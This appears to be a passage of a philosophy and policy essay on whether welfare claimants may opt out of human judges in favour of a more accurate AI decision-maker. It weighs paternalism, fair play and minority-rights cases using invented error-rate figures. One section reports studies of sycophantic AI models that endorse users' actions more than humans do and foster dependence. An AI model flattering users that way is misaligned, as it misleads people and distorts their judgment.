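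But Turner says this defence holds only if governments do not seem to think themselves better than the people they govern. Benefits agencies may find this harder than most public bodies do, because many claimants already suspect officials of looking down on them. The defence also concerns only respect. A claimant who wrongly loses an income is harmed just as much even if the rule that led to the mistake was impersonal.

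The kind of good the group has in mind matters more. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects people's choice of means, from strong paternalism, which overrides their ends. Suppose the claimant wants a correct decision and chooses the AI because it makes fewer errors. The choice serves that end, so a weak paternalist has nothing to correct. The group might instead say that the claimant should care more about being judged by a fellow human being, the kind of recognition Susienka defends. This is strong paternalism because it tells the claimant what to value.

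A defender of the right could argue, without appealing to the claimant's good, that it is wrong for a machine to judge a person. Philosophers call this legal moralism. Dworkin's example is a ban on "dwarf tossing", a barroom contest in which people compete to throw a person with dwarfism, who consents, is paid and wears protective gear. A legislator might ban the contest as degrading even if it harmed nobody. Such an argument for human judges would not be paternalistic, but it would have to explain why a wrong that the claimant does not feel should count for more than a mistake that costs the claimant an income.

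### What dissenting members lose

Suppose that 30,000 of the invented agency's 100,000 appellants want an AI decision, and that their cases are typical. The judges would decide 4,500 of those cases wrongly and the AI 2,400. The cost of a ban is the difference:

extra mistakes = people who want the AI × (judges' error rate − AI's error rate) = 30,000 × (0.15 − 0.08) = 2,100 a year

This is a net figure, and the number of people whose result would change is larger. If the judges' errors and the AI's were unrelated, the judges would get 4,140 cases wrong that the AI would get right, and the reverse would happen in 2,040 cases. A ban would therefore spare some dissenting members a wrong decision. But nobody can say in advance which ones, so each of them can reasonably complain that the ban raises their risk of a wrong decision by 7 percentage points.

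Some of the extra mistakes would also favour claimants. If a third of the 2,100 were awards to people who did not qualify, the public would pay for those 700 mistakes, and the other 1,400 would be wrongful refusals of dissenting members' claims. The loss also depends on the judges' error rate. If they reduced it to 10%, perhaps by letting the AI check their work, the ban would cause 600 extra mistakes instead of 2,100.

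Real gaps can be much wider than the invented one. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses. An earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the AI or the physician works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests, much as doctors do with patients. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

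If 100 people with conditions like those in the hard cases wanted the AI's diagnosis but had to accept a generalist's instead, they would receive 47 more wrong diagnoses. The figure would be 33 for the emergency cases and 7 for the appeals example.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The Korean news report *"Better than a doctor"* (Park, 2026) relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases as difficult as the hardest ones in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The researchers could also compare each answer with a known diagnosis, whereas people may disagree about whether a parent's illness excuses a missed deadline. Still, the study makes it hard to dismiss a preference for AI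 as mere enthusiasm for technology, because a patient who chose the system over a generalist for its greater accuracy would have a good reason.

### A right to a better decision

Aziz Huq thinks that people have a stronger claim to a good decision than to a human one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq finds no general basis for a right to a human decision in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, in the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or in harm to others. Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that a court could enforce. The proposal covers decisions that agencies make in large numbers and with enough past data to make useful predictions. It includes welfare decisions but excludes many civil and criminal trials.

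Huq also doubts that human judgment is kinder. In a passage that Cary Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review, Huq describes how, in a busy system, a person can face a powerful stranger who examines their failings, perhaps hastily, and may dislike them. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine might protect a person's dignity better. Coglianese adds that many people already like automated systems. For example, people who use eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. A dispute over a purchase matters less than an appeal about rent money, but some claimants wait years for a hearing, and Coglianese thinks that many of them might prefer an automated one.

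These arguments directly weaken the paternalistic case for the right. A group that refuses opt-outs for the claimant's own good has to believe that a human decision is better for the claimant, and Huq shows that this belief may often be false. But it can also be true. In one of Huq's own examples, Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when a conscientious human looked into it.

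Groups sometimes choose human judgment even when it is less accurate. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes and went back to using people, who found far fewer. The residents may have had good reasons to distrust the tool, but the decision left some households with defective pipes whether or not they shared that distrust.

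A right to a better decision would not give every dissenting member what they want. It would protect a claimant who wants the AI because it makes fewer mistakes, but if judges came to make fewer mistakes than the AI, the same right would send the claimant back to a judge. Someone who wants the AI because they would rather not describe an illness to a stranger would need a different argument.

### Sunstein on choosing not to choose

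The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplies an argument for this objection that does not depend on how accurate AI decisions are. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein observes that people often choose to leave a decision to somebody else. A patient asks the doctor to pick the treatment, and an employee accepts the standard pension plan without reading about the others. If officials make such people decide for themselves because they think deciding is good for people, they override the choice to delegate. Sunstein counts that as paternalism, even if the officials think they are promoting freedom.

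The argument needs some adjustment to apply to appeals. Sunstein's patient gives away the power to choose a treatment, whereas the claimant never had the power to decide the appeal and wants a say only in who decides it. An official who insists on a human judge therefore doesn't force the claimant to make any extra decisions. But the claimant's preference about who should decide, like the patient's, is as much their own as a preference about the outcome. If the group would respect a claimant's wish to be represented by a lawyer instead of speaking at the hearing, it should at least explain why the wish to use the AI is different.

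Sunstein accepts that making people choose can be worthwhile, for instance when they learn from it, and much of Sunstein's other work defends milder ways of influencing people. With the economist Richard Thaler, Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how options are presented that predictably affects behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing people's incentives. An agency that thought judges were better for claimants could send every appeal to a judge unless the claimant ticked a box for the AI. The starting option strongly affected choices in Bambauer and Risch's survey, so this default could keep many claimants with the judges while leaving the AI available to anyone who wanted it. If the group's only aim is to look after claimants, it is hard to see why it needs a ban.

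### Whether preferences for AI are informed

The group could answer that many claimants don't understand what they are asking for. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go.

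The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the most detailed version of this view. As Dworkin summarises it, when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out faulty reasoning, but must respect a voluntary choice that follows. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg adds that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be. Losing an appeal can mean losing a home, so the agency could reasonably require more than a hurried tick on a form.

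In the appeals system, this test would justify a short delay in which the agency told claimants how often the judges and the AI are wrong, whether the AI reads medical letters as well as figures, whether they can explain themselves to it, and what they can do if they lose. The agency could ask them to confirm the choice a few days later. The test would not justify refusing a claimant who understood the information and still wanted the AI.

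A soft paternalist would support a ban only if informing people failed, and some recent experiments suggest that it might. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI had written the rest, which physicians had sorted by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. On average, they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and they were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice.

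In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning puzzles. They let participants consult an AI assistant and secretly made it give wrong answers to some of them. When the assistant was wrong, participants scored about 15 percentage points lower than people without one, yet having access to the assistant made participants more confident. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

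People also like systems that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

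A claimant could make the same mistakes. Someone who has prepared an appeal with a friendly chatbot, and heard repeatedly that the case is strong, may expect the agency's AI to agree. Someone else may read a fluent sample decision and assume it is accurate. If the AI's true error rate were 20% and claimants believed it was 8%, the 30,000 who chose it would face 6,000 mistakes a year instead of the judges' 4,500. Respecting their preference would then lead to 1,500 more mistakes a year, and few of these claimants would have chosen the AI had they known its true error rate.

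But the participants in all three studies were judging an AI by its answers. A claimant who relies on independently audited error rates does not have to judge the quality of its answers. The experiments are a good reason to publish audited figures and to discourage claimants from relying on their impressions of a chatbot, but a weaker reason to disregard a claimant who has read those figures. Most of Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose the more accurate decision-maker when they knew that the error rates differed.

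Some people would still misunderstand, even after a careful explanation. Suppose that a third of the 30,000 claimants did. A ban would protect those 10,000 from a confused choice, but it would also take the choice away from the 20,000 who understood it and lead to 1,400 more mistakes in their cases. If the AI really was more accurate, the ban would leave the confused claimants worse off too. They would have picked the better option, though for bad reasons, and the ban would lead to another 700 mistakes in their cases.

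### Applying the same test to people who prefer humans

Claimants who prefer a human judge can be just as misinformed. They may think that judges make fewer mistakes or have time to read every page of the file. Some may have developed algorithm aversion after seeing an algorithm fail. Lobel lists other biases that could lead people to favour humans, including attachment to the status quo, distrust of anything that seems artificial, and overrating human performance. Huq adds that humans can be as opaque as machines, so claimants who prefer a judge because they think human reasoning is easier to see may be wrong about that too.

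A soft paternalist who discounts a preference for AI because it may rest on a mistake also has to ask whether preferences for humans rest on mistakes. In the appeals example, mistaken preferences for humans would do more harm. Suppose that 20,000 of the 70,000 claimants who stay with the judges do so only because they wrongly believe the judges are more accurate. Together they would receive 1,400 extra wrong decisions a year. A group that worried about uninformed choices would try to reach these claimants first, since those who chose AI out of confusion at least ended up with the more accurate option.

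Treating the two preferences differently can be reasonable if the risks differ. A bad habit in one of the agency's judges affects 250 cases a year, whereas a fault in the AI could affect all 30,000 before anyone noticed. An audit from last spring may reveal little about software that the supplier updated in the summer. These risks are good reasons to check the AI more often than the judges, and to suspend opt-outs when its error rate is unknown. They support a ban only while nobody can measure how well the AI performs.

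Paternalism is also a problem for those who would push people towards AI. Lobel wants the law to correct both "algorithmic adoration" and algorithmic aversion, but most of the proposals would increase automation, in some circumstances by prohibiting human intervention. Lobel also argues against a general right to know when an AI has made a decision, partly because the knowledge may cause undue distrust. By Feinberg's standard this is a mistake, because people cannot make an informed choice between a human and an AI if they don't know which one they are getting. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Keeping claimants uninformed so that they will accept an AI is as paternalistic as refusing them one.

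Many people would keep their preference even if they had all the facts. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study seemed to want more from human review than fewer mistakes. A claimant may know that the judges make almost twice as many mistakes as the AI and still want to be heard by a person. Another may know that the AI cannot sympathise and prefer it for that reason, after years of being pitied by officials. Neither claimant has made a factual error that a soft paternalist could correct.

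An agency that applied the test fairly would give every claimant the same information and then accept either choice. More claimants would probably opt out, although some would return to the judges after learning that they could not explain themselves to the AI. If opt-outs rose from 30,000 to 50,000, a group that cared only about whether claimants chose well would have no reason to object. A group might still object because the judges would have half as many cases to learn from, but it would then be objecting on behalf of its other members.

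## Whether protecting others justifies binding the dissenting member

A group that keeps AI out of its appeals can answer the charge of paternalism by explaining that it sends the claimant to a human judge so that everyone in the scheme continues to have skilled judges. It need not hold any view about what is good for the claimant. Governments often restrain people for the sake of others, and a rule that does so, such as one requiring a factory owner to filter chimney smoke, is not paternalistic.

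The comparison with smoke is too quick, though, because smoke physically affects the neighbours, whereas a claimant who goes to the AI just doesn't bring the judges a case. When a family stops using the village shop and it closes, the neighbours lose something they valued. But few people would say the family had harmed them, and fewer still would want a law to send the family back. A defender of the right therefore has to explain why the law may hold members to a shared arrangement that some of them want to leave. The best-known explanation of that kind concerns the length of the working day.

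### Mill's argument about working hours

In *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, Mill imagined that factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, because their wages would stay about the same. No worker could get the shorter day alone. Someone who went home after nine hours while the others worked ten would lose the job or a tenth of the pay. If the others did go home after nine hours, each worker could gain by staying for a tenth and earning extra. Each worker would therefore rank the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

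1. This worker works ten hours and everyone else works nine.
2. Everyone works nine hours.
3. Everyone works ten hours.
4. This worker works nine hours and everyone else works ten.

A worker does better by working ten hours, whatever the others do. If they all act on that, they all work ten, although each would prefer that everyone worked nine. A law against the tenth hour gives them the nine-hour day they all prefer.

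Gerald Dworkin took up the argument in an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism* (1972), using the example of a law that sets a forty-hour week. Critics of such laws say that workers who really wanted shorter hours would agree on them voluntarily, so the law must be imposing someone else's idea of their interests. Dworkin replies that compulsion may be the only practical way to get something that everyone concerned recognises as a benefit. In Mill's words, the law would then "give effect to" the workers' own judgment instead of overruling it.

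Some dissenting members are in the same position as these workers. Nina, an invented claimant, wants the AI to decide her own appeal because it makes fewer mistakes. She also wants the scheme to have good judges in ten years, when she may have a more complicated case. She would most like to use the AI while everyone else goes to the judges. Failing that, she would rather everyone went to the judges than that everyone was free to leave and the judges disappeared. If enough departures would ruin the judges, a ban does for Nina what the nine-hour day does for the worker, even though she may resent it on the day of her appeal.

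An example from Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, helps explain why such a rule is not paternalistic even when everybody objects to it. Three people are about to fight. Each wants to punch one of the others, and each is somebody else's target. A fourth person separates them. All three may be annoyed, but each is safer because somebody else is restrained, and none benefits from the restraint on himself. Nina likewise gains because the rule holds back everyone else's cases. She gains nothing when it holds back her own, since one appeal makes no difference to 400 judges.

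Members who want human judges will lose them if enough other claimants leave, however loyally they take their own appeals to the judges. A sceptic might suspect the group of disguising paternalism as the protection of others. Dworkin thinks a government would be wrong to say that a ban on making cigarettes only stops manufacturers from harming others, because smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking. The group's case is more like a ban on pollution, because the people who breathe the air cannot avoid the harm by themselves.

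### Members who do not share the goal

Mill's argument works because he supposed the shorter day would benefit all the workers. He offered the example as an illustration and said he would not recommend such a law in the circumstances of his time. In a real factory, some workers would have preferred ten hours and more money even if everyone else had worked ten hours too, so the law would only have made them worse off.

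Oscar, another invented claimant, is like those workers. He thinks the scheme should stop using judges altogether, because that would cut everyone's risk of a mistaken decision from 15% to 8%. A ban cannot give effect to his judgment, because he opposes the ban. If the group answers that Oscar would welcome the judges if he understood their purpose, it is again arguing from his own good and is again open to the charge of paternalism.

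Many members will fall between Nina and Oscar. Dworkin points out that motorcyclists who dislike helmet laws usually value their safety but value riding without a helmet more. Similarly, a claimant may be glad that human judges exist but care more about lowering the risk of losing the rent money. The claimant shares the group's goal but ranks it differently, and a rule that enforces the group's ranking overrules the claimant's.

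The agency cannot use their requests to tell these people apart, because all of them ask for the AI. It would also have to ask, "Would you vote to keep the judges if everyone, including you, had to use them?" Surveys like Bambauer and Risch's measure only whether people want a human or an AI to decide their own case. Suppose that 20,000 of the 30,000 claimants who want the AI would vote to keep the judges. Of the 2,100 extra mistakes a year that a ban would cause in the 30,000 claimants' cases, 1,400 would affect the people for whom Mill's argument works and 700 would affect the other 10,000.

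### One rule with several reasons behind it

Grill argues that a single law can be paternalistic towards some people and not towards others. Most chainsaw buyers are happy that the law keeps unsafe ones off the market, but the same law is paternalistic towards a libertarian buyer who wants to take the risk. In another of Grill's examples, someone removes the sleeping pills from a shared home to protect a suicidal resident. The other resident, who sometimes can't sleep, also loses the pills, but as a kind of collateral damage, since nobody removed them for that resident's good.

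A ban on AI decisions could affect members in all these ways. If the group adopts it because some claimants are too easily impressed by technology, it is paternalistic towards those of them who object. A claimant who has studied the error rates and still wants the AI is in the position of the resident who can't sleep. The ban isn't meant for that claimant's good and doesn't insult their judgment, but it burdens them just as much. Claimants who would have chosen a judge anyway have nothing to object to, and members who never appeal feel no restriction.

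Lawmakers' reasons may differ too. Imagine a board of nine votes unanimously for the ban. Four members want to keep the judges in practice, three think human judges are better for claimants, and two want to protect the judges' jobs. To call the ban as a whole paternalistic, we would have to decide how many benevolent votes are enough. Grill prefers to apply the word to particular reasons for interfering with particular people, so here it fits only the three members' concern for claimants who do not want their help. Without that concern, the ban has to be justified by keeping the judges in practice and protecting their jobs.

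Majority support does not settle the matter either. Several philosophers in the 1980s, including Dworkin and Feinberg, held that a law is not paternalistic if most of the people it restricts consent to it and lawmakers passed it for the majority's benefit. Their examples included adding fluoride to drinking water. If 70,000 of the 100,000 appellants want human judges, the ban might pass this test. But Grill notes that people may vote for a restriction to protect a minority they think foolish, which is itself paternalistic. Even defenders of the 1980s view accepted that such a law could be unfair to those who did not consent.

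Oscar's remaining complaint is about that unfairness. Even if he accepts that nobody is trying to improve him, he can object to running a higher risk of a wrong decision for the sake of something he doesn't want.

### Whether dissenting members owe a fair share

The usual reply to people who benefit from a joint effort but refuse to contribute is the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955. Hart argued that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. During a drought, for instance, a household that waters its lawn every night takes advantage of neighbours who are letting theirs die. John Rawls developed the principle in the 1960s and later limited it to just arrangements whose benefits a person has voluntarily accepted.

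Hart's version supports a ban less than it first seems to. It rests on the sacrifices other people have made, and the 70,000 claimants who prefer a judge don't see going to one as a sacrifice. Only people like Nina, who would rather use the AI but hold back for the sake of the judges, have a grievance against Oscar. If there are few of them, Oscar owes little under this principle, however many other people like having judges.

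Robert Nozick attacked the principle itself in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and draw up a list of 365 names, including yours. Each person runs the system for a day, playing records, telling stories and reading the news. Nozick thought you would have no duty to give up your day when it came, even if you had enjoyed listening, because people cannot put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. He added that if you did have such a duty, the burden on you should at least not exceed what you had gained.

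The judges' skill reaches members rather as the broadcasts reach the neighbours. Oscar did apply for the benefit, but that hardly means that he accepted human judges too, since he had no way of taking one without the other. Nozick's point about cost can also be put into figures. Suppose that the benefit is worth $10,000, that half of the 30,000 people who want the AI qualify for it, and that two-thirds of the ban's 2,100 extra mistakes are wrongful refusals. That makes 1,400 wrongful refusals among 15,000 people, an added risk of 9.3 percentage points each:

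average cost to a qualifying claimant = 0.093 × $10,000 ≈ $930

By Nozick's standard, such a claimant would owe the group their case only if the judges' survival was worth more than about $930 to them. Nina might well agree that it is worth that much to her, but Oscar would say it is worth nothing to him.

Oscar may be wrong about that. George Klosko, who has defended fair play against Nozick, argues that some goods, such as national defence, are so important that people are obliged to help provide them even if they never chose to receive them. Human judges might be one of these goods for people who use the AI. Somebody would have to hear the appeals if the system broke down, and establishing that it gets 8% of cases wrong requires people who can recognise a wrong decision. The group would be asking Oscar to do his part for others, and his own benefit would only show that he had received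 something in return, so this argument does not bring paternalism back.

The dissenting member does not necessarily owe the group his own appeal. A few dozen judges might be enough to check the AI, and people normally pay for shared goods through taxes. The group would have to show that it needs his case as well as his money. It might be able to, since judges learn by deciding real appeals, but it is unlikely to need every appeal.

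### What a group may demand of its own members

Kymlicka, a philosopher known for defending the rights of cultural minorities, distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from decisions by outsiders, from internal restrictions, which a group places on its own members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kymlicka thinks minorities are entitled to special protections because they have a harder time than the majority in keeping access to their own culture. *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998) gives examples of external protections, such as reserving land for an indigenous people or making newcomers wait before they can vote in local elections. Kymlicka is much more reluctant to allow internal restrictions.

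A collective right to human judgment can be used against outsiders or against the group's own members. If the members invoke it to stop a finance ministry from replacing the 400 judges with software to save money, it is an external protection. When the agency invokes it to refuse Oscar, it becomes an internal restriction. The members could keep the protection and give up the restriction, so that the ministry would have to keep funding the judges but a claimant would not have to use them.

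The two are hard to separate if the ministry can point to empty hearing rooms as a reason for cuts. Holding on to Oscar's case then becomes a way of defending the judges' budget. Kymlicka describes a similar pattern among minorities whose lands and institutions the wider society has failed to protect. Unable to control outsiders, they put pressure on the only people they can control, their own members. Kymlicka thinks this may explain the pressure but does not justify violating members' human rights. Losing the option of an AI decision is much milder than most of the restrictions Kymlicka has in mind, but it still seems right that, if the danger comes from the ministry, the group should try to bind the ministry before binding its own members.

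The legal philosopher Denise Réaume reaches a similar conclusion by considering what groups have rights to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Réaume's idea of a participatory good as one that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. Friendships, team games and lively parties are participatory goods. Clean air is a public good but not a participatory one, because each person breathes it separately. Réaume thinks that only groups can have rights to participatory goods, and that these rights bind outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to help. They do not entitle a linguistic minority, for example, to force reluctant people to speak its language. A duty to speak it would be too heavy, and some participatory goods exist only when people take part willingly.

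How far this helps Oscar depends on what the right protects. If the aim is recognition between a claimant and a judge who meet as equals, a claimant may get little of it if he is there only because the agency refused to let him leave. If the aim is to maintain the judges' skill, Oscar could benefit without ever meeting a judge, as he does from clean air, and governments do compel people to contribute to goods of that kind. Réaume's argument is a good reason against forcing recognition on people, but it doesn't settle whether the group may require them to bring their cases to human judges to train those judges.

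Dwight Newman, who defends the rights of groups as entities in themselves, would also ask how binding Oscar serves Oscar's own interests. Newman's "service principle", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, allows a group to make demands on its members only if those demands serve the members' interests. These include their interests as members, which can sometimes outweigh their interests as individuals. The group could therefore appeal to Oscar's need for somebody to check the AI, but not merely to the fact that most other members like having judges.

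### Why leaving is a poor substitute for an opt-out

In *Rights of Exit* (1998), Leslie Green observes that churches, universities, clubs and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. Green has also drawn attention to "internal minorities", minorities within minority groups, who may need protection from the group as well as from the wider society.

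Even those who rely on members' freedom to leave disagree about what that freedom requires. Kymlicka writes in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that Chandran Kukathas thinks a formal legal right to leave is enough. Raz wants members to know what other lives are open to them and to have the skills to succeed in the wider society. Susan Okin asks for more, including government action against sexist customs that make it hard for women to leave.

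Oscar has a formal right to leave, because nobody forces him to claim the benefit. But if he withdraws his appeal to avoid an added risk that costs about $930 on average, he gives up any chance of $10,000. By Raz's standard he has no effective exit. No other scheme pays the same benefit, so better information or education would not give him one.

Oscar could also move to a country where an AI decides appeals. David Hume mocked the idea that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language consents to a government by staying under it. Hume wrote that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea. Oscar would need a visa, a home and a job, and his new country might not pay benefits to recent arrivals. He might also lose whatever he had built up in his old country. Green cites a 1970 case in which Canada's Supreme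 Court refused two men a share of their Hutterite colony's communal property after the colony had expelled them.

An opt-out would change who decides one appeal, while emigration would change nearly everything else in Oscar's life and might not get him an AI decision. The freedom to leave can justify strict rules in a private arbitration service that people join because they like its methods, but it does very little to justify them in a public benefits scheme.

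### How necessary a restriction must be

International human rights law has dealt with several conflicts between a minority and one of its members. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture together. A committee of independent experts hears complaints from individuals, and its conclusions carry weight with governments, although they are not court judgments.

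In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee considered the case of a Maliseet woman who had lost her legal status as an Indian by marrying a man without that status. A Maliseet man who married an outsider would have kept his. After her marriage broke up, she wanted to live on the Tobique Reserve again but had no legal right to. Canada argued that the law protected the reserve's land and that indigenous people disagreed about changing it. The committee accepted that a state could limit who lived on a reserve in order to protect its resources and its people's identity. But it found that excluding Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, and that Canada had violated Article 27.

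The committee decided the case on Lovelace's own circumstances. It did not estimate what would happen if many others returned, although Canada had told it that about 510 women a year had married out between 1965 and 1978. A group that worries about thousands of opt-outs could fairly say that it can learn little from one woman's return to her home.

Numbers mattered more in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Ivan Kitok v. Sweden* (1988). Kitok came from a Sami family that had bred reindeer for more than a century, but he had lost his membership of the local Sami village, which refused to readmit him. Swedish law gave only village members the right to herd. Sweden argued that the pastures could feed about 300,000 reindeer, enough to support no more than 2,500 of its 15,000 to 20,000 Sami. The committee held that a restriction on an individual member must have a reasonable and objective justification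 and be necessary for "the continued viability and welfare of the minority as a whole". It had "grave doubts" about how the law treated Kitok but found no violation, noting that he could still graze his reindeer, hunt and fish, though not as of right.

Sweden also described the dispute as one between Kitok and other Sami. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that Sweden had passed the law and was responsible for it. Similarly, an agency that refuses Oscar an AI decision could not escape responsibility by saying it was only respecting the other members' wishes.

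In *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2024), the UN Human Rights Committee applied its test more strictly to the case of a young Sami herder, Jovsset Ante Sara. To stop overgrazing, Norway had ordered herders to reduce their herds, and told Sara to cut his from 116 reindeer to 75, too few to make a living. The committee asked whether the limit was in the interests of all members of the minority, whether applying it to the people who complained had a reasonable and objective justification, and whether it was necessary for the minority's viability and welfare. It agreed that herds had to shrink. But the Sami Parliament had wanted to exempt herds of 200 or fewer, and only 15 of the 157 herding units in the wider area were that small. The committee found a violation because Norway had not shown that it needed to refuse the exemption.

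This case is the closest of the three to a dispute over opt-outs, because the committee examined the refusal to make an exception and not just the policy as a whole. If an agency could let a tenth of claimants use the AI without endangering its ability to keep judges, the general importance of having judges would not justify refusing those claimants. An important difference is that Lovelace, Kitok and Sara all wanted to take a fuller part in their group's life, while Oscar wants to take less. Article 27 protects access to a culture and does not entitle anyone to an AI decision.

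French-speaking parents in Quebec who wanted English schooling for their children were more like Oscar. Quebec law generally limited publicly funded English schools to children with a family history of English schooling in Canada. In Gosselin v. Quebec (2005), parents who did not qualify argued that this was discrimination, and the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected their claim. It held that members of Quebec's French-speaking majority had no constitutional right to publicly funded schooling in English and could not use the guarantee of equality to undo the constitution's compromise on schools for linguistic minorities.

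The judgment shows that a democracy's highest court can allow a community to hold its own members to a shared institution. But the court was interpreting the constitution and did not measure how much these families would harm French by leaving. The families could also pay for a private English school that took no public money, whereas Oscar cannot buy a binding decision on his benefit from anyone else. And a language may depend on wide use more than judging does, since a judge needs a steady supply of cases but not everyone's. Kymlicka explains that if newcomers can conduct their public lives in the majority's language, a minority's language may lose its leading place and eventually cease to be viable.

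### A test with three parts

Taken together, the arguments and cases suggest that a group may hold a dissenting member to human judgment only if three conditions are met:

- **Real threat:** departures would seriously damage the group's ability to judge its own affairs.
- **Necessity:** no milder rule would prevent the damage.
- **Fair burden:** the members who lose the AI do not bear an excessive share of the cost.

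The first condition comes from Mill's argument, since without a threat a rule has no common problem to solve. The second comes from the Human Rights Committee. The third addresses Oscar's case, since he may get little from the judges and they would raise his risk of losing his income. The group and the agency should bear the burden of proof, as Norway did, because they are asking for the restriction and have the records.

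A group could satisfy the test too easily if it could define the threatened good however it liked. If the good were "everyone going to the same judges", a single departure would destroy it, and a total ban on opt-outs would always be necessary. The threatened good must therefore be something the group can do, such as deciding difficult appeals well or correcting the AI. Equal treatment still matters, but a group that relies on it should defend it openly as a reason to refuse opt-outs and explain why equality requires 15% of everyone's decisions to be wrong.

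To apply the test to the appeals example, suppose that each of the 400 judges must hear at least 150 appeals a year to stay competent, or 60,000 in total. The table compares a total ban with a limit that reserves only that many appeals for the judges.

| Members who want the AI | Appeals left if all of them leave | Extra appeals the judges need | Extra mistakes under a ban | Extra mistakes under a limit |
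|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 |
| 42,000 | 58,000 | 2,000 | 2,940 | 140 |
| 70,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 4,900 | 2,100 |

If 30,000 members dissent, the ban fails the first condition because the judges would still have 175 appeals each without it. If 42,000 dissent, the threat is real, but the ban fails the second condition because it would hold back 42,000 people to obtain 2,000 cases. Even if 70,000 dissent, it would hold back 40,000 more people than the judges need. These results depend on the invented minimum of 150 appeals per judge. If the judges needed 250 each, every departure would leave them short, although the agency might then ask whether it could manage with fewer judges.

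A limit would still have to meet the third condition. Suppose the scheme covers two million people. All of them may benefit from having competent judges, but in the last row of the table the 2,100 extra mistakes would fall on the 30,000 claimants whom the limit held back, many of them short of money. If two-thirds of those mistakes were wrongful refusals of a $10,000 benefit, these claimants would lose $14 million in total, or $7 for each person in the scheme. The agency could raise that money and use it to pay each of the 30,000 about $470, or to give them a second hearing if they lost.

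Money would not make up for every mistake. Someone who loses a home because a judge misread a medical letter has lost more than the benefit, and $470 would not repair that. A fair limit would let claimants in that much danger use the AI first, and would take the required cases from people who could more easily wait for a correction.

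## How one person's opt-out affects everyone else

A single opt-out removes one appeal from a system that hears 100,000 a year, and no judge would notice. If opt-outs damage a group's ability to judge its own affairs, they do so mostly through their combined number. That ability may be a threshold good, a shared good that survives some departures but fails once too many people leave. A group that wants to refuse opt-outs needs a rough idea of where the threshold lies, which depends on whether the group is worried about its judges' skill, their budget, the cases they see or the people who still come before them.

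### Practice and skill

*Ontological deskilling*, an article on medical expertise, describes a common account of how professionals lose skills. When doctors delegate tasks to machines, they and their trainees have fewer chances to repeat those tasks, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned. An opt-out similarly takes away a case from which a judge could have learned.

The best-known evidence of skill loss after people start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared examinations without AI in the three months before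 the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the software.

Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to manage without help.

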